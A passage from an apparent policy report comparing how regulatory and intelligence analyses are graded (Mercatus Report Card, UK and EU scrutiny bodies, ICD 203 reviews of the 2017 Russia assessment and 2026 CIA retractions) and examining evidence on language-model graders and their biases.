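Agencies earned the smallest share of the available points, 28%, for their plans to measure results later. Among the four parts of the quality score, they scored lowest on their analysis of the problem. They gave no significant evidence of the problem's existence, size or cause in 48% of cases, and reasonably thorough evidence in only 13%. An agency that misunderstands the problem is likely to miss the best solution. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration issued a safety rule for all animal food, although its evidence of harm concerned pets and pet food. Ellig argues that a rule for pet food alone would have cost much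 less.

Of the analyses, 70% did a reasonable job of naming alternatives, but only 19% considered a wide range. Only 12% thoroughly examined how people would change their behaviour in response to the rule and what that would cost. Only 21% covered who would benefit reasonably thoroughly, and only 31% did so for who would bear the costs.

An analysis can quantify a rule's benefits and still be poorly reasoned. The Department of Agriculture estimated that inspecting catfish plants would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish. It had assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken. This analysis would pass a checklist that covers only whether an agency quantified the benefits. Earlier researchers who used such checklists found that 70–80% of analyses described a problem that justified the rule, while the Report Card's scorers found that 42% did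 so reasonably thoroughly.

### Whether the scorers agreed

The Mercatus Center's *Appendix* lists the pairs of scores that two scorers gave 111 rules before discussing them. The scores were identical 39% of the time and within two points 93% of the time. The 93% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because scorers giving out the same mix of scores at random would have been within two points about 75% of the time.

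Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

The Mercatus Center reports a kappa of 0.45, which is moderate by a common convention. Recalculating it from the published table shows that it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. If only identical scores count, observed agreement is 39.1%, agreement expected by chance is 18.1%, and kappa is (0.391 − 0.181) / (1 − 0.181), or about 0.26. Weighting is reasonable for a six-point scale, but readers should know that the 0.45 figure includes it.

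After discussion, kappa rose to 1 because each pair had to agree on a single score. Another pair might have agreed on a different score.

The scorers agreed least on whether the agency had used its analysis. Their scores matched only 31% of the time for general use and 27% for the role of net benefits, so the findings on use deserve more caution than the rest.

### Whether anyone used the analysis

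Ellig finds that 59% of the rules had no explanation of how any part of the analysis affected a decision. This finding is slightly harsh because the 59% includes scores of 2, which the scale defines as some relevant discussion. Only 22% had a reasonably thorough explanation.

*The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* (Ellig and McLaughlin, 2010) found that better analyses also showed more signs of use. This may be because good analysis persuades officials, or because officials who care about evidence both commission better work and describe its influence more fully. The same people scored quality and use, which could also explain the link.

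The published documents are also an imperfect guide to an analysis's influence, because economists may change a rule in private meetings that leave no record. Agencies also have a legal reason not to say that they relied on an analysis, since opponents can then challenge it in court. Still, Ellig and McLaughlin cite a review of earlier research by the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (not the psychologist Philip Tetlock), who found no strong support for the view that economic analysis had a significant general impact.

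Ellig also looked for conditions that were associated with better analysis. The party in the White House made no significant difference to scores. Analyses for rules that the Bush administration finalised in its last weeks scored about three points lower out of 20, other things being equal. Scores also tended to be lower when OIRA had only an acting head, which fits the idea that agencies take more care when the reviewer has political backing.

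### Fit for purpose in Britain

In Britain, the reviewers are the Regulatory Policy Committee, a group of independent experts. According to its *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*, the government appoints them from business and academia by open competition. Departments send the committee an options assessment, which compares possible solutions, and later an impact assessment of the proposal's likely effects.

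The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) rates each one green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose) on three things:

- The department must explain the problem and why the government needs to intervene.
- It must consider a range of options, including doing nothing, measures other than regulation, and exemptions for small businesses.
- It must support its preferred option with evidence.

A serious failure on any of these usually means a red rating, so a department can't make up for a missing rationale with an excellent cost estimate. The ODNI Rating Scale has no such minimum. The committee separately rates two other parts, the scorecard of expected impacts and the plan for monitoring and evaluation, from "very weak" to "good". These ratings don't affect the colour, so an assessment can be green even if the department has no adequate plan for finding out whether the policy works.

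The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. Only 70% were rated green on first submission. In most other cases the committee sent a private warning and the department revised its work, and 95% were green in the end. The committee that told departments what to fix also graded the revisions, so some of this gain may reflect skill at answering reviewers. The most common concerns were the rationale and the options, much as in the American results.

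A red rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee is embarrassing but has no legal force. The committee gave one to the Home Office's assessment of the Immigration and Asylum Bill in August 2026. Its *RPC opinion* (2026) states that the rating does not stop the department from going ahead with the legislation.

The committee reads the finished assessment, where a spreadsheet error may not be visible. Britain's Aqua Book, which the Treasury first published in 2015, addresses that risk. It followed a review of government models after the Department for Transport cancelled the West Coast rail franchise competition in 2012 because of modelling mistakes.

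The Aqua Book separates the commissioner, who needs the analysis, from the analyst who does it and the assurer who checks it. Under its guidance, good analysis is repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective and robust, and the analyst understands and manages the uncertainty. The amount of checking should match the risk. The Aqua Book has no scoring scale or outside grader. If the assurer finds a fault, the analyst should correct it, or the commissioner should at least know about it before using the result.

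### A board that can delay a proposal

The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has more power. The European Commission describes it as an independent body within the Commission, made up of a senior official as chair, four other officials and four outside experts. Members work full-time on the Board, usually for a single three-year term, and have no policy duties. They review draft impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal, and their opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative.

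After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. After a second, only a Commission vice-president can put the proposal to the commissioners, who decide whether to proceed. A politician therefore has to take responsibility for overriding the reviewers.

Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research institute, cites a 2023 source reporting that about 40% of the Board's opinions on impact assessments had been negative. The main weaknesses were in defining the problem and comparing options. Only about 40% of assessments fully estimated costs, and even fewer fully estimated benefits.

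In 2022 the Commission overrode two negative opinions from the Board and proposed a directive on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains. In 2025 it proposed postponing parts of that directive and narrowing a related one on sustainability reporting. Bruegel notes that the changes to the reporting directive addressed problems the Board had raised at the start. This suggests that the Board's warnings were sound, though it doesn't prove that the Commission had come to agree with them, because businesses had also been pressing for simpler rules.

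A department can avoid a bad grade if nobody requires an assessment. The Commission published eight packages of simplification measures in 2025 without any impact assessments, citing urgency and political importance. The European Ombudsman criticised it for not properly justifying the exemption. The European Parliament and member governments also rarely assess their own amendments, so the final law may differ a lot from the version the Board reviewed.

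Pass rates are a poor way to compare countries. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) found 41% of assessments acceptable, compared with Britain's 70% at first submission. The gap may be because Swedish officials write worse assessments or because Swedish reviewers are stricter.

### Policy criteria and the nine standards

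Most of the nine tradecraft standards have some counterpart in the original Report Card, which is the most detailed of these rubrics.

| Tradecraft standard | Closest Report Card criterion |
|---|---|
| Sources | Readers can verify the data |
| Uncertainty | The analysis covers uncertainty about the problem, benefits and costs |
| Information, assumption and judgment | Readers can verify the models and assumptions |
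| Alternatives | The agency compares a broad range of options |
| Relevance | Benefits are outcomes that matter to people's lives |
| Logic | A coherent theory, with evidence, links the rule to its benefits |
| Change of view | None |
| Accuracy | The agency plans to measure results |
| Visual information | None, though a layperson should be able to follow the analysis |

To grade recommendations, the policy rubrics add criteria for a baseline, options for action, costs and benefits, and who gains and loses. The Report Card also gives points for explaining how the analysis affected the decision. Intelligence analysts could not reasonably meet that criterion, since they finish their reports before policymakers act on them.

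The Report Card's main gaps concern evidence. Its scorers did not judge the reliability of the underlying science, and their criteria include no equivalent of a source descriptor or a separate statement of confidence. An agency also loses no points for reversing its earlier view of a problem without explaining why.

Intelligence analysts use "alternatives" to mean other explanations or outcomes, while policy analysts use it to mean other actions the government could take. Sudmark's ministry could compare ten responses and score well without asking whether it has understood Norland. Reviewers of strategic advice would need to check for both kinds of alternatives.

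### Analysis written after the decision

A common objection to all these grades is that the analysis often comes too late to matter. Ellig (2015) told a US Senate committee that impact analyses often seemed to be advocacy documents for decisions already made. Sally Katzen, who once ran OIRA, has made the same complaint. Ellig also describes a government economist whose managers altered the cost and benefit estimates. When budget officials objected to the figures, the White House told them to stop objecting.

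In Europe, member governments or the Parliament have often specified the preferred option before the analysts begin, according to Bruegel. The analysts can still write a clear comparison, but they know which option it has to favor.

Ellig's figures provide some evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that early decisions always ruin the analysis. If they did, rules on a president's signature priorities should score worst, but they scored no worse than other rules. However, an earlier study by Ellig and Conover found much weaker analysis behind homeland-security and health-care rules that agencies had issued under very tight deadlines. An analysis done after the decision can also be useful if it exposes the government's reasoning to public criticism or changes details of the rule.

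Reviewers mostly respond by examining analyses earlier. The Report Card's scorers evaluated proposed rules because an agency is less likely to change its mind once a rule is final. Britain's options assessments serve a similar purpose, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024) argues that scrutiny before public consultation might have a much bigger impact. Reviewers also insist that analyses include a serious "do nothing" option, and they publish their opinions so that legislators can see the weaknesses in the analysis.

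Reviewers can't tell from any of this when the minister decided. A department can include two hopeless options to make its favourite look good, just as an intelligence analyst can add a token alternative. Reviewers could make this harder by requiring departments to state what would change the recommendation. Sudmark's ministry could say that it would recommend doing nothing if the chance of restrictions fell below 30%, and the reserve if ministers gave enough extra weight to poor households. Someone defending a decision already made could invent such thresholds, but outsiders could check them against the figures.

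Evaluating a policy after it takes effect should expose analysis that merely justified it, but these evaluations are often weak. The Board found that the quality of the Commission's evaluations reached an all-time low in 2024, according to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025). Many relied on the opinions of small, self-selected groups, and their conclusions often did not match the evidence. In the United States, the Report Card checked 108 rules for a plan to measure their effects, and only one had a reasonably complete plan.

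## Disputes over who applies the standards

ODNI's routine grading of randomly chosen reports causes little public argument. The disputes are over special reviews, which officials or politicians order because a report has already become a political issue. Both sides usually appeal to the same tradecraft standards.

### Three reviews of one assessment

On 6 December 2016 President Obama asked the intelligence agencies for everything they knew about Russian interference in that year's election. The CIA, FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) prepared a joint assessment, and ODNI published a declassified version on 6 January 2017. The three agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. Most of the argument since has been about their further judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI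 had high confidence in that judgment, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman and a Democratic vice chairman, released its full review in April 2020. Its staff read the sources and interviewed the people who wrote and managed the assessment. The committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* refers to "proper analytic tradecraft" and reports no significant problems with it.

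Republican staff in the House reached a much harsher verdict in the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025). They wrote it at the direction of Devin Nunes, who chaired the committee in 2017, but it stayed classified until July 2025. Its first finding was that most of the assessment's judgments were sound, according to emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a blog post hostile to the report. The other seven findings are criticisms of the judgment about Trump. The Daily Wire's *Declassified House Report Blows Holes in Core Narrative of Trump-Russia Collusion* quotes the staff's conclusion that this judgment did not meet the intelligence directive's analytic standards.

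The CIA's own analysts wrote the third review at the request of the agency's director, John Ratcliffe. Their *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) applies ICD 203 by name. The reviewers found the assessment's tradecraft mostly robust and more rigorous than that of most joint assessments, but faulted the "aspired" judgment on several standards.

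| | Senate committee | House staff | CIA reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Concerns about some sources, but none that compromised a judgment | Three of the 15 reports behind "aspired" were flawed, and the judgment depended on them | The key report was credible, but the authors should have explained its uncertainties |
| Confidence | High and moderate were both reasonable | The evidence did not support the judgment | Moderate was more consistent with ICD 203 |
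| Alternatives | No formal analysis of competing hypotheses, partly for lack of time | The authors ignored other explanations and contrary intelligence | The authors explored no alternatives and left out some contrary reporting |
| Steele dossier | Not used in the main text or to support any judgment | Mentioned in the main text | Mentioned in the main text as support for "aspired" |

The dossier was a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer.

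### Why the verdicts differed

The dispute over confidence is partly about what counts as a source. In the assessment's glossary, high confidence "generally" meant high-quality information from multiple sources. The CIA reviewers found that the assessment emphasised a single secret report in support of the "aspired" judgment. The rest of the case was the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and the inference that hurting Clinton helped Trump in a two-person race. The reviewers called this inference sensible but wanted more direct evidence. The Senate committee treated the public statements, media coverage and secret intelligence as a range of support.

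The CIA reviewers also concluded from the case that analysts should express high confidence *only* when they have multiple high-quality sources. That rule is stricter than the glossary's, where the word "generally" allows exceptions. Moderate confidence still seems the better grade here. Everyone at the drafting meeting accepted high confidence for Russia's other two aims, which several good sources supported, but the NSA and a few others objected to it for this one.

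The secret report said that Putin was "counting on" Trump's victory, which could mean that Putin wanted Trump to win or that he expected it. According to The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*, House staff offered another reading, that Putin was counting on Trump to win the Republican nomination later that month. The staff argued that giving only one interpretation violated ICD 203. The CIA reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found the authors' interpretation the most consistent with it, but they also quoted a senior officer who said that "five people read it five ways". The authors may well have chosen the best reading but still needed to warn the president that there were others.

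The reviewers disagreed about how far a deadline excuses the omission of alternatives. The CIA's main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to agree it with other agencies. ICD 203 allows for short deadlines, which helps the Senate committee's case. The CIA reviewers replied that the election was over and they saw no clear operational need to hurry. Obama had wanted the work finished before he left office on 20 January.

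The omission of contrary evidence is harder to excuse. The CIA reviewers said that a small body of credible reporting suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won. In one case, the authors cited the part of a report that supported their other judgments but left out a part that conflicted with "aspired". House staff also found that the authors had omitted contrary intelligence, but gave that intelligence far more weight than the CIA reviewers did. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) quotes the House staff as saying that including it would have made the claim look "implausible—if not ridiculous". ICD 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary evidence, so the Senate committee's clean verdict looks generous on this point.

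The dossier brought the standard of using all available sources into conflict with the standard of judging their quality. FBI officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they had to include the dossier because the president had asked for everything. CIA analysts objected that nobody had vetted the material. The agencies settled on a two-page annex, with a disclaimer that the analysts had not used the material to reach their conclusions.

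The Senate committee took the disclaimer as accurate, but the CIA reviewers pointed out that the main text referred to the annex in the fourth bullet point supporting the "aspired" judgment. Both may be right, since the analysts may have reached their conclusion without the dossier, but a reader who sees it listed under a judgment will take it as evidence.

Reviewers also depended on the agencies for evidence. The FBI gave the Senate committee the wrong document for one footnote, a summary of Steele's material, and took until January 2018 to supply the right one. House staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, but the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) says the FBI refused them access to working-level analysts.

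House staff also used hindsight. They set out to judge what the agencies knew in December 2016, but emptywheel points out that they cited a February 2018 indictment when it helped their case. They also left out later evidence that Putin had favoured Trump. A review of process should apply the same cut-off date to evidence on both sides.

Party loyalty can't fully explain why the committees reached different verdicts, because Republicans controlled both when the inquiries began. The Federalist's *Senate Intel Committee Still Running Interference for Russia Collusion Nonsense* (2020), which sides with the House, attributes the split to the committees' "wildly different approaches to oversight". One difference was that the Senate inquiry was bipartisan, while only the majority's staff wrote the House report.

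### Quoting the convenient half

Politicians then used the reviews selectively. When Ratcliffe released the CIA review, he wrote that Obama's officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals", according to The Japan Times. He didn't mention that the reviewers had found the overall assessment defensible. Three weeks later, ODNI used the House report to allege a "treasonous conspiracy" to manufacture an assessment that officials knew was false, although House staff had accepted most of the assessment's judgments.

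House Intelligence Committee Democrats did something similar on a smaller scale. Their *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) cites the CIA review as confirming that the dossier played no role in the assessment's conclusions. The passage it quotes praises the assessment's handling of sources, gaps and confidence levels but does not mention the dossier. The response also leaves out the criticism of the fourth bullet point.

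### The reports the CIA withdrew

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA reports. The CIA (2026) said the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of presidential appointees, had identified them while reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed. According to Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026), relaying the New York Times, the board reviewed about 300 reports, and the CIA retracted 17 and revised two.

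The agency released redacted versions of three of the reports. The descriptions below draw on the extracts in The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026).

| Date | President | What the analysts wrote |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Obama | Governments in the Middle East and North Africa were putting LGBT people under pressure, which was hindering US initiatives on their rights |
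| July 2020 | Trump | Pandemic shortages of contraceptives would probably undermine efforts to limit population pressures that were holding back economic development |
| October 2021 | Biden | Women were taking on roles in white extremist movements and helping their ideas to last |

In IANS's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias*, a senior official calls the 2021 report a prime example of how analysts should not spend their time, and objects that it discussed foreign political debates instead of actual threats of violence. The official also says that two of the reports relied on advocacy sources, including Planned Parenthood and the Human Rights Campaign. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the retractions. He said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence" (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel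 reports that agency says failed to meet standards*).

Senator Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, agreed that analysts must meet the standards but objected to who was applying them. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), he argues that intelligence professionals, rather than a politically appointed board, should make these judgments.

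Brian O'Neill, who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the three reports and found no case for withdrawing them. He writes in *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, that the reports make clear judgments, cite their reporting and do not recommend policy. Other former officials told the New York Times that the reports mostly reflected the priorities of earlier administrations.

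That last point answers the complaint about wasted time, since relevance depends on who the readers are. If the Obama administration was promoting LGBT rights abroad, its officials had a use for a report on the obstacles, even if their successors would not. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) makes a similar case for the 2021 report, which covered supporters of two groups that the first Trump administration had named in its counterterrorism strategy.

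Stabile also argues that events confirmed the report. Dallas Humber, a woman who made propaganda and recruited for an extremist network, received a 30-year prison sentence in 2025. Her case shows that the subject was worth studying, but one case can't show that the report was well reasoned.

The complaint about sources is stronger. An advocacy group can be the best available source on its subject, but it has an interest in the conclusion. Anyone can check whether the released reports identify such sources and describe their leanings, and whether they include alternatives, probability terms and policy advice. The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026) says that the 2021 report encouraged others to run messaging campaigns, which would contradict O'Neill. That claim holds only if the report recommends such campaigns rather than just describing them.

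Outsiders cannot judge the redacted evidence or the 16 reports that the CIA did not release. Even a report's full text could not show whether the analysts left out intelligence that contradicted them. In its announcement, the agency did not match particular faults to particular standards. It said the three reports deviated from "the President's expectations" of independence, a less precise test than the nine standards. On the public evidence, the CIA has not justified withdrawing these three, though its complaint about sources deserves an answer.

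The three reports come from three administrations, including Trump's own, which counts in the CIA's favour. But the board could still have been selective about subjects. According to an official quoted by the New York Times, most of the other flagged reports also dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion.

Suppose strict graders would fault 30% of all CIA reports on at least one standard. A board that read 300 reports would find about 90 with faults, and could then retract the 19 whose subjects it disliked. Every retraction would cite a real fault, but the choice of which reports to retract would still be political.

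### Dismissals at the National Intelligence Council

In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the two most senior officials at the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. Stabile notes that the council had reportedly contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The council judged that the government probably was not directing it.

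Gabbard's office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, sees them as part of a campaign of firings that teaches intelligence officers to keep quiet. The timing fits the critics' account but does not prove Gabbard's motive. A charge of bias against the two officials would be more convincing with examples of standards they had broken.

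### What safeguards could have done

In a blind review, graders don't know who wrote a report or whom it helps. Nobody could disguise the whole 2017 assessment, but reviewers could have tested the dispute over its confidence level separately by giving analysts an invented case with the same structure: one credible but ambiguous source, supportive state media and a few contrary reports. If most had chosen "moderate", the CIA reviewers' view would have had support that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Trump. Graders could have scored the Venezuela assessment among other papers from the council without knowing which one was controversial.

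Sampling rules fixed in advance would have helped most with the 2026 retractions. The CIA produces thousands of reports a year, so the 300 that the board reportedly read from a decade are at most about 1.5% of the total. If the board suspected that reports on social issues had worse tradecraft, it could have drawn one random sample of those and another of everything else, then had people grade both without knowing why the reports were chosen. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second had serious faults, about 200 reports from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test. The total of 400 is only about 100 more than the board reportedly read. Sampling would not have helped with the 2017 assessment, since everyone wanted a verdict on that one document.

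Having several reviewers helps if they are independent. Even the harshest reviewers of the 2017 assessment accepted most of it, and both House Republicans and CIA analysts found that it neglected alternatives. Readers can trust these shared findings more than any single review. In 2026 the second opinion came from Ratcliffe's own deputy. It would have been more convincing if ODNI's regular graders had scored the 19 reports without seeing the board's conclusions.

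These reviews also involved some of the same people, so they are not entirely separate opinions. Nunes directed the House review and, according to IANS, chaired the advisory board's review as well. The Washington Examiner's *Ratcliffe sends watchdog referral and begins declassification on classified House GOP report* recounts that Ratcliffe, as Director of National Intelligence in 2020, sent the House findings to the intelligence watchdog. As CIA director, he then commissioned the 2025 review and ordered the 2026 retractions. This overlap does not make the findings wrong, and the CIA analysts clearly did not tell Ratcliffe only what he wanted to hear.

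The analytic ombuds can investigate what happened before a report was finished, as it did in a dispute over intelligence on the 2020 election. After complaints from several agencies, the ODNI ombudsman interviewed analysts and managers and found politicisation "from above and below". Senior officials had delayed a report on election threats and made what looked like politically motivated edits. Some China analysts were reluctant to put forward findings that might support policies they disliked. ODNI's graders scored that year's election reports in the usual way and found no evidence of politicisation, but politicisation rarely shows in a finished text.

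The ombudsman reported his findings in January 2021, two months after the election, and he could only recommend changes. In December 2016 an ombudsman could have given the two heads of the CIA's Russia centre another way to press their objections to the dossier and the "aspired" judgment. They had already put their case to the CIA director, John Brennan, but the agencies had only about ten days to settle the matter. In the Venezuela case the ombudsman would have had to investigate a decision by the Director of National Intelligence, who runs ODNI, where the ombudsman works. That kind of inquiry needs someone outside ODNI, such as a congressional committee with staff from both parties.

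## Having AI grade analysis against the standards

In April 2026, two months after the CIA withdrew or revised 19 reports for poor tradecraft, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI would help analysts check their drafts against the same standards. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that these AI "coworkers" will also help draft key judgments and edit for clarity, but Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says they will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

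Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor says the report was written without human involvement, a stronger claim than Defense One attributes to Ellis. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or says whether anyone graded it. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, mentioned neither the report nor the coworkers in a speech about technology on 30 June. In the published text, the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), he promises to take "smart risks" with AI and says that only people can decide which path to follow.

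An older programme has a narrower aim. In January 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research arm, announced REASON, a programme to build software that would comment on an analyst's draft much as a grammar checker does. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the software would point out relevant evidence the analyst had missed, including contrary evidence, and identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, but would not write the report. IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the programme and have an independent team test whether reports improved, according to its *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), but warned that there was "no guarantee of success". Proposals were due in May 2023, so the work could run into 2027. The programme's page listed no results as of August 2026.

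Nobody appears to have published a test of how well AI grades reports against ICD 203. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks how to verify that a model's own summaries comply with the directive, a related question that it treats as open. The available evidence on AI grading comes from other kinds of writing, including school essays, biology answers and long research reports.

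### How a language-model grader works

A language-model grader is a language model that scores a text against a rubric. Setting one up takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the rubric, with a description of what earns each score.
2. Software puts the rubric, the question and the report into a prompt, along with instructions on how to answer.
3. The model returns a score, usually with its reasons.
4. Researchers compare its scores with those that human experts gave the same texts.

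The last step tests the model by comparing its grades with the experts' grades. Suppose the experts give the hurried Norland paragraph 0 for sources, 1 for relevance and 0 for logic, as in the earlier example, and the model gives it 0, 1 and 2. The average error is (0 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 0.67 of a level. Dividing this by 3, the range of the scale, gives a normalised mean absolute error of 22%. An agency should also look at the errors on each standard, because the average doesn't show that the model was right about two standards and badly wrong about logic.

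### A simple prompt did best

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for RAND, compared five ways of setting up a grader:

- **Single rubric:** the model gets the whole rubric and the text in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with examples and rules for difficult cases.
- **List of items:** the model checks one required item at a time, answering yes or no, and software adds up the answers.
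- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software chooses how much each should count.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy keeps rewriting the prompt to reduce the errors on practice examples.

They tried these on four sets of texts that experts had already graded: 235 essays by American school pupils, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests. For the last set, the score reflected how far a model had complied with the request. The table gives the average errors when GPT-4.1 was the grader.

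| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| List of items | not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% | not tested |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | not tested | not tested | 23.5% |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| People without expertise | 15.9% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |

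The single rubric was the best method or within half a point of it on every task. Dev and colleagues suspect that a more detailed rubric can add noise. The optimised prompts were tuned on practice examples that GPT-4.1 itself wrote, and the improvements may not have carried over to real texts. Smaller models, however, graded the biology answers better when they checked one item at a time.

GPT-4.1 made smaller errors than the non-experts on both tasks where the researchers compared them, and it cost less than a thousandth as much. Only the difference on essays was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, and each comparison involved just three people. Beating non-experts is also a weak test for an agency whose own raters are experienced analysts. On the Rating Scale, an error of 13% would be about 0.4 of a level, equivalent to being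 one level off on two of every five standards.

An agency should therefore try the plain Rating Scale before anything more elaborate, but it shouldn't assume that the plain version will work best. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which yes-or-no checklists made AI graders agree more closely with people. The RAND tasks also called for one score per text, whereas a tradecraft review needs up to nine, and asking for them all at once may work less well than asking for each separately. The RAND researchers tested five older models, none designed to reason at length before answering, so current ones may do better.

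### Grading long reports

Most tests of graders use texts of a few hundred words or fewer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words. They measured how often a grader ranked two texts as experts did. On most of the tasks the experts could also call a tie, and a grader had to match that too, so guessing would often earn less than 50%. Here are the results for two of the models:

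| What the grader compared | GPT-5.2, no rubric | GPT-5.2, with rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese | 47% | 71% | 59% | 72% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 36% | 44% | 44% | 57% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 33% | 20% | 78% | 61% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 41% | 39% | 46% | 39% |

A rubric helped these models grade both sets of research reports but made them worse at judging the content of scientific surveys. A grader that works well on one kind of report may therefore fail on another that looks similar. The last row shows that these graders did no better than chance at judging insight, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to automate tradecraft reviews. Critics of ICD 203 have long said that no checklist can capture insight.

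Part of the trouble is that experts also disagree about long reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. These results are encouraging, but with only ten pairs, its true rate of agreement with an individual expert could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

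AI graders can also be stricter than people. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) tested one on reports about racial bias in Californian sentencing. The grader's overall scores were only 0.05 lower than people's, but it gave 0.75 for the discussion of the data's limitations, where people gave 0.94. If an intelligence agency used a grader like that, its analysts would soon learn to add caveats, whether or not a policymaker needed them.

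### What graders favour

People often worry that graders reward length. *DEER* (2025) found little sign of this across 800 AI-written expert reports, either overall or within most of its 50 tasks. But the writers of those reports had no reason to pad them, so *DEER* did not test a grader against writers who did. In the forecasting tournament, people who knew that raters would grade their process wrote longer rationales and forecast less accurately.

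An AI grader may give too much weight to surface errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites studies in which models marked essays lower than people did and penalised minor errors that people let pass. Such a grader might treat a typo as seriously as a missing source.

The bias that matters most for the CIA's plan is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing. High marks for its own work don't prove bias, because the work may really be better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) dealt with this problem by using criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text followed a formatting instruction. When a text failed a criterion, graders could be more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On medical conversations, where the criteria were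 more subjective, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own medical answer with how a panel of other models ranked the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so the models were probably responding to something in the writing. They favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

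The CIA's AI coworkers are supposed to help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the standards. If one model does both, it will be checking its own writing, so a model from another developer would be a safer checker. Ellis has said the agency wants to use several suppliers, though his reason was to avoid depending on any one company.

### Why three copies are barely better than one

The Melbourne experiment suggested averaging at least three independent raters. An agency might try to copy this by running the same model three times. But averaging helps only to the extent that raters make different mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then *k* raters are worth

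$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

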